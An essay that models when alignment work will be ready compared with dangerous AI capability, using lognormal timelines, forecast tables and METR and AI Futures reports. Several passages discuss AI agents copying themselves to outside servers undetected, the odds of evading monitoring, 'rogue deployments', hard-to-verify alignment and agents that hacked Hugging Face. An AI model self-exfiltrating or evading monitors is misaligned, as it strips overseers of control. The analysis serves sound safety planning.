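
Alignment has to be ready before AI systems become dangerous enough to need it, so a method that takes three years to develop is early if those systems take fifteen and late if they take two. A forecaster therefore has to correct two uncertain dates, and the correction matters most when it applies to one date more than the other.

### Does danger come before dependability?

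A dangerous capability can do harm even if it usually fails, whereas people can rely on a safeguard only once it almost always works. Suppose a criminal has an AI agent that breaks into 1% of the networks it attacks. After 500 independent attacks, the chance that it has broken into at least one network is 99.3%. Suppose an AI company has a filter that blocks requests for this kind of help but misses 1% of them. Out of 500 requests, about five will get through. For a 90% chance of stopping all 500, the filter has to miss fewer than one in 4,700.

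Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI system does not have to match every human ability to be very dangerous, because it only has to surpass enough of them.

The time needed to reach high reliability may therefore delay safeguards more than it delays dangerous systems. On tasks like METR's, AI systems probably reach 99% success two to three years after they reach 50%. If safeguards improve at a similar pace, which nobody has measured, dangerous systems could arrive years before dependable safeguards, even if work on both began at the same time.

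The counterargument is that an unreliable AI system makes a poor threat when it acts alone. To copy itself to an outside server and stay hidden, it has to complete many steps, and a mistake can expose it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, each failure leads to discovery with probability d, and discovery ends the matter. The chance that the system ever succeeds is

s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

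If s is 1%, the chance is 2% when the company notices half the failures and 50% when it notices one in a hundred. The asymmetry is therefore large for an anonymous criminal, who loses little by failing, and small for an AI agent that is closely monitored. But the monitoring is itself a safeguard, so it has to be dependable too.

Some evidence suggests that today's agents are already reliable enough to be a concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Agents at that time still needed help with most long research tasks. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, since starting such a group is much easier than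 keeping it running for a month. The asymmetry seems real to me for misuse, and weaker but still present for AI systems acting on their own.

### How forecasters already allow for the gap

Some capability forecasts already include the time between a good test score and dependable work, so adding an uplift for the same gap would count it twice. The clearest example is the "benchmarks and gaps" model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025) used it in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

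The model first predicts when AI will reach a score of 1.5 on five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. That is roughly what the best human would average. It then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining difficulty. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch is a forecasting group.

| Remaining difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
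|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

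The ranges are wide and skewed toward longer delays. For working without clear feedback, Lifland's median is 6 months and his 80% range runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The model then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. In April 2025 it gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

FutureSearch helped write the forecast but disagreed with its co-authors about the dates. Dan Schwarz, a FutureSearch forecaster, said the biggest disagreement was over work without feedback. He argued that if a software project takes a person six months, developers could hardly spend much less than six months building an AI that can do it, because they need that long to check one result.

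The mathematics also had problems. A simpler companion model gave substantial weight to a curve on which the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so on this curve today's abilities barely affect the forecast. The benchmarks-and-gaps code had a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In one example, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 times instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the bug shifted the median date by about nine months.

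The model gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland published 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of 2030, this lengthened the forecast time by about 40%. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he wrote that the later date now looked more accurate. According to the same update, AI was progressing at an estimated 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

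By November he had reason to doubt that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers without humans than the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, Lifland's uplift moved his forecast in the wrong direction, and FutureSearch's longer gaps were even further off.

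The main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

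One estimate from one company is weak evidence for moving a forecast so far. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3 (1.4^0.8), not 1.7. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

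Much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts. This is a reason to be wary of moving capability dates later, but it does not justify leaving alignment dates unchanged, because much alignment work has no clear answer to check against.

### Two dates instead of one

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the relative correction matters. Suppose the times until dangerous capability and adequate alignment both have a median of four years and follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. If the standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for alignment, the 80% range is 1.9 to 8.6 years for capability and 2.1 to 7.6 years for alignment.

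If we multiply the alignment median by m, the chance that alignment is ready first is

P = Φ( −ln(m) / √(σc² + σa² − 2ρσcσa) )

Here σc and σa are the two standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the dates, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. When m is 1, P is 50%. When m is 1.5, about the median overrun for British IT projects, and the dates are independent, ln(1.5) is 0.405 and the square root is 0.781, so P is Φ(−0.52), or about 30%.

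| Alignment median | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent, with a 20% chance alignment never finishes | Correlation of 0.5, with the same 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 years | 30% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| 8 years | 19% | 11% | 15% | 9% |

The more closely the arrival dates of alignment and capability are correlated, the less likely the one with the later median is to come first. If alignment has the later median, it comes first only if it goes unusually well compared with capability, and this is less likely when the same events speed up or delay both. For example, a chip shortage that delays both kinds of work does not help alignment catch up.

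Speeding up capability and alignment equally doesn't help, for the same reason. If capability would take four years and alignment six, doubling the speed of both cuts those times to two and three years. The gap shrinks from two years to one, but AI improves twice as fast during that year, so it gets just as far ahead of alignment as before.

The last two columns multiply each result by 0.8 to account for a one-in-five chance that alignment research never finishes, assuming that this failure is independent of how soon capability arrives. With equal medians, this lowers the chance that alignment finishes first from 50% to 40%.

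The chance that alignment arrives before capability depends on the ratio of their median forecast times. Multiplying both medians by 1.5 gives 50%. If alignment takes 1.5 times as long as forecast and capability only 0.8 times as long, the chance is 21%, assuming the two dates are independent. The second adjustment is reasonable because capability milestones have a record of arriving early, but the safety record is too short to estimate the multiplier for alignment.

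### Can AI do the alignment research?

The main hope for faster alignment is that AI will do much of the work. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI gave this as one reason for building an automated researcher, which could also study safety. But in the same report the company warned that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding confident, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem, although such a warning can also help it argue for rules that bind its rivals.

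AI can't speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose alignment needs four years of research that AI can accelerate and two years of checking and trial use that it can't. Capability needs three and a half years of research and half a year of checking and trial use. If AI makes the research five times as fast, alignment takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years and capability takes 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 years. Alignment would then take about 2.3 times as long as capability, up from 1.5 times.

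These numbers could be the wrong way round, because capability work also has steps that can't be rushed, such as long training runs and building data centres. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, allows for such delays by adding a 25% chance that the final stage, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, takes at least six months. But there are reasons to expect more slow steps in alignment. A test that takes an afternoon can often show that a model is more capable, while checking that it will behave well in situations nobody has tried takes much longer. Schwarz's argument about six-month projects applies more strongly to a research result that experts may dispute for years.

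Researchers also have to trust the AI that does the work. A slightly misaligned automated researcher might produce a flawed method that people approve because it looks convincing. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in a very bad position.

Judging by the work agents do now, AI will probably bring forward the dates for monitors and filters by more than the date for a general solution to alignment. AI is already fast at well-defined safety work, such as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks. But in OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what researchers' agents produced, and people still chose the priorities.

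A company can also choose what its AI researchers work on. In the example above, if they worked only on alignment, alignment would take 2.8 years and capability would still take four, so alignment would be finished first. That requires the company and its competitors to hold back their most profitable use of the technology.

### Might alignment be easier than feared?

Alignment timelines could also need to be shortened. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances OpenAI had worked on for a long time. He also points out that useful alignment methods have tended to come from general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was essential to the first AI assistants.

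Companies also have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions. Halstead thinks it plausible that alignment will become the bottleneck for fully automated coding. If so, poor alignment would limit how useful these systems are, and alignment and fully automated coding would arrive closer together than a forecaster who treats them separately would expect.

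Developers might not need a complete solution either, because they could align each system just well enough to help align the next one. If that cut the median time to alignment in the two-date model from four years to three, alignment would come first 64% of the time, or 70% with a correlation of 0.5. Correlation now raises the chance that alignment comes first because alignment has the earlier median.

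I find this more persuasive for everyday behaviour than for rare, high-stakes situations. Pachocki himself calls one of the main training methods very effective in the average case but potentially brittle outside it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Pachocki also expects confidence in monitoring to become more of a bottleneck because models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. A new model could therefore be better aligned than the old one even though its developers are less able to confirm it.

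### Planning for a late date

The easiest adjustment is to multiply the published alignment timeline by an uplift factor. This doesn't change the chance of success, but it can show that a plan that seemed to have a 50% chance has only a 30% chance. For a defined safeguard, such as a monitor for a known kind of misbehaviour, an uplift of about 1.5 seems a sensible start if the original schedule includes no allowance for delay. For a general solution, planners should separately state the chance that it is never found. Managers may treat a long estimate as permission to start later.

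The next table shows how other changes affect the 30% case, in which the median is four years for capability and six for alignment, and the two dates are independent.

| Change | Chance that alignment is first |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Double the spread of the alignment date | 36% |
| Start alignment work a year earlier | 40% |
| Delay capability by a year | 40% |
| Delay capability by two years | 51% |

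A wider range better reflects the uncertainty when forecasts are unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. But a wider range alone doesn't make a plan more cautious. In the table, it raises the chance that alignment comes first, because very early dates become more likely along with very late ones. It also raises the chance that alignment takes more than 12 years, from 8% to 24%. Planners should therefore both widen the range and move the median.

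Starting alignment work a year earlier has the same effect in the model as delaying capability by a year, provided the extra year is as productive as the later ones. It may be less productive, because researchers can't study a system that doesn't exist yet. The safest work to start early is work that takes a long time whatever the AI system, such as training evaluators or agreeing on standards of evidence.

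Release conditions remove the need to forecast. A company promises to release a model only after it passes certain safety tests, however long that takes. If the tests are good and the company keeps its word, a late safeguard delays the product instead of exposing the public to a model without it. However, the release date becomes unpredictable, and the company may lose customers to a rival with weaker conditions.

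Someone must also be able to tell when a condition applies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts can't tell with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, safeguards may start months late. Conditions on release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. These are the models METR studied for rogue deployments, and they are the most likely to speed up AI research. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which addresses part of this problem.

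Slowing capability work affects the odds most directly, and probably has the greatest drawbacks. Patients wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped to find, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He still hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

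A slowdown also has to cover more than one model. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the models' use of computing power in the affected research fell by 59% the following week. Use by other models rose enough to replace about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. Unless a company decides where the spare computing power goes, its researchers will probably use it for other capability work.

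The estimate of ten percentage points from a year's delay also depends on alignment research continuing at full speed during that year. If the best alignment ideas come from studying new models, a complete halt could slow alignment research as well as capabilities research, and some of the year would be wasted. It would be better to let safety researchers keep using the most capable existing models and give them the computing power that the postponed training run would have used.
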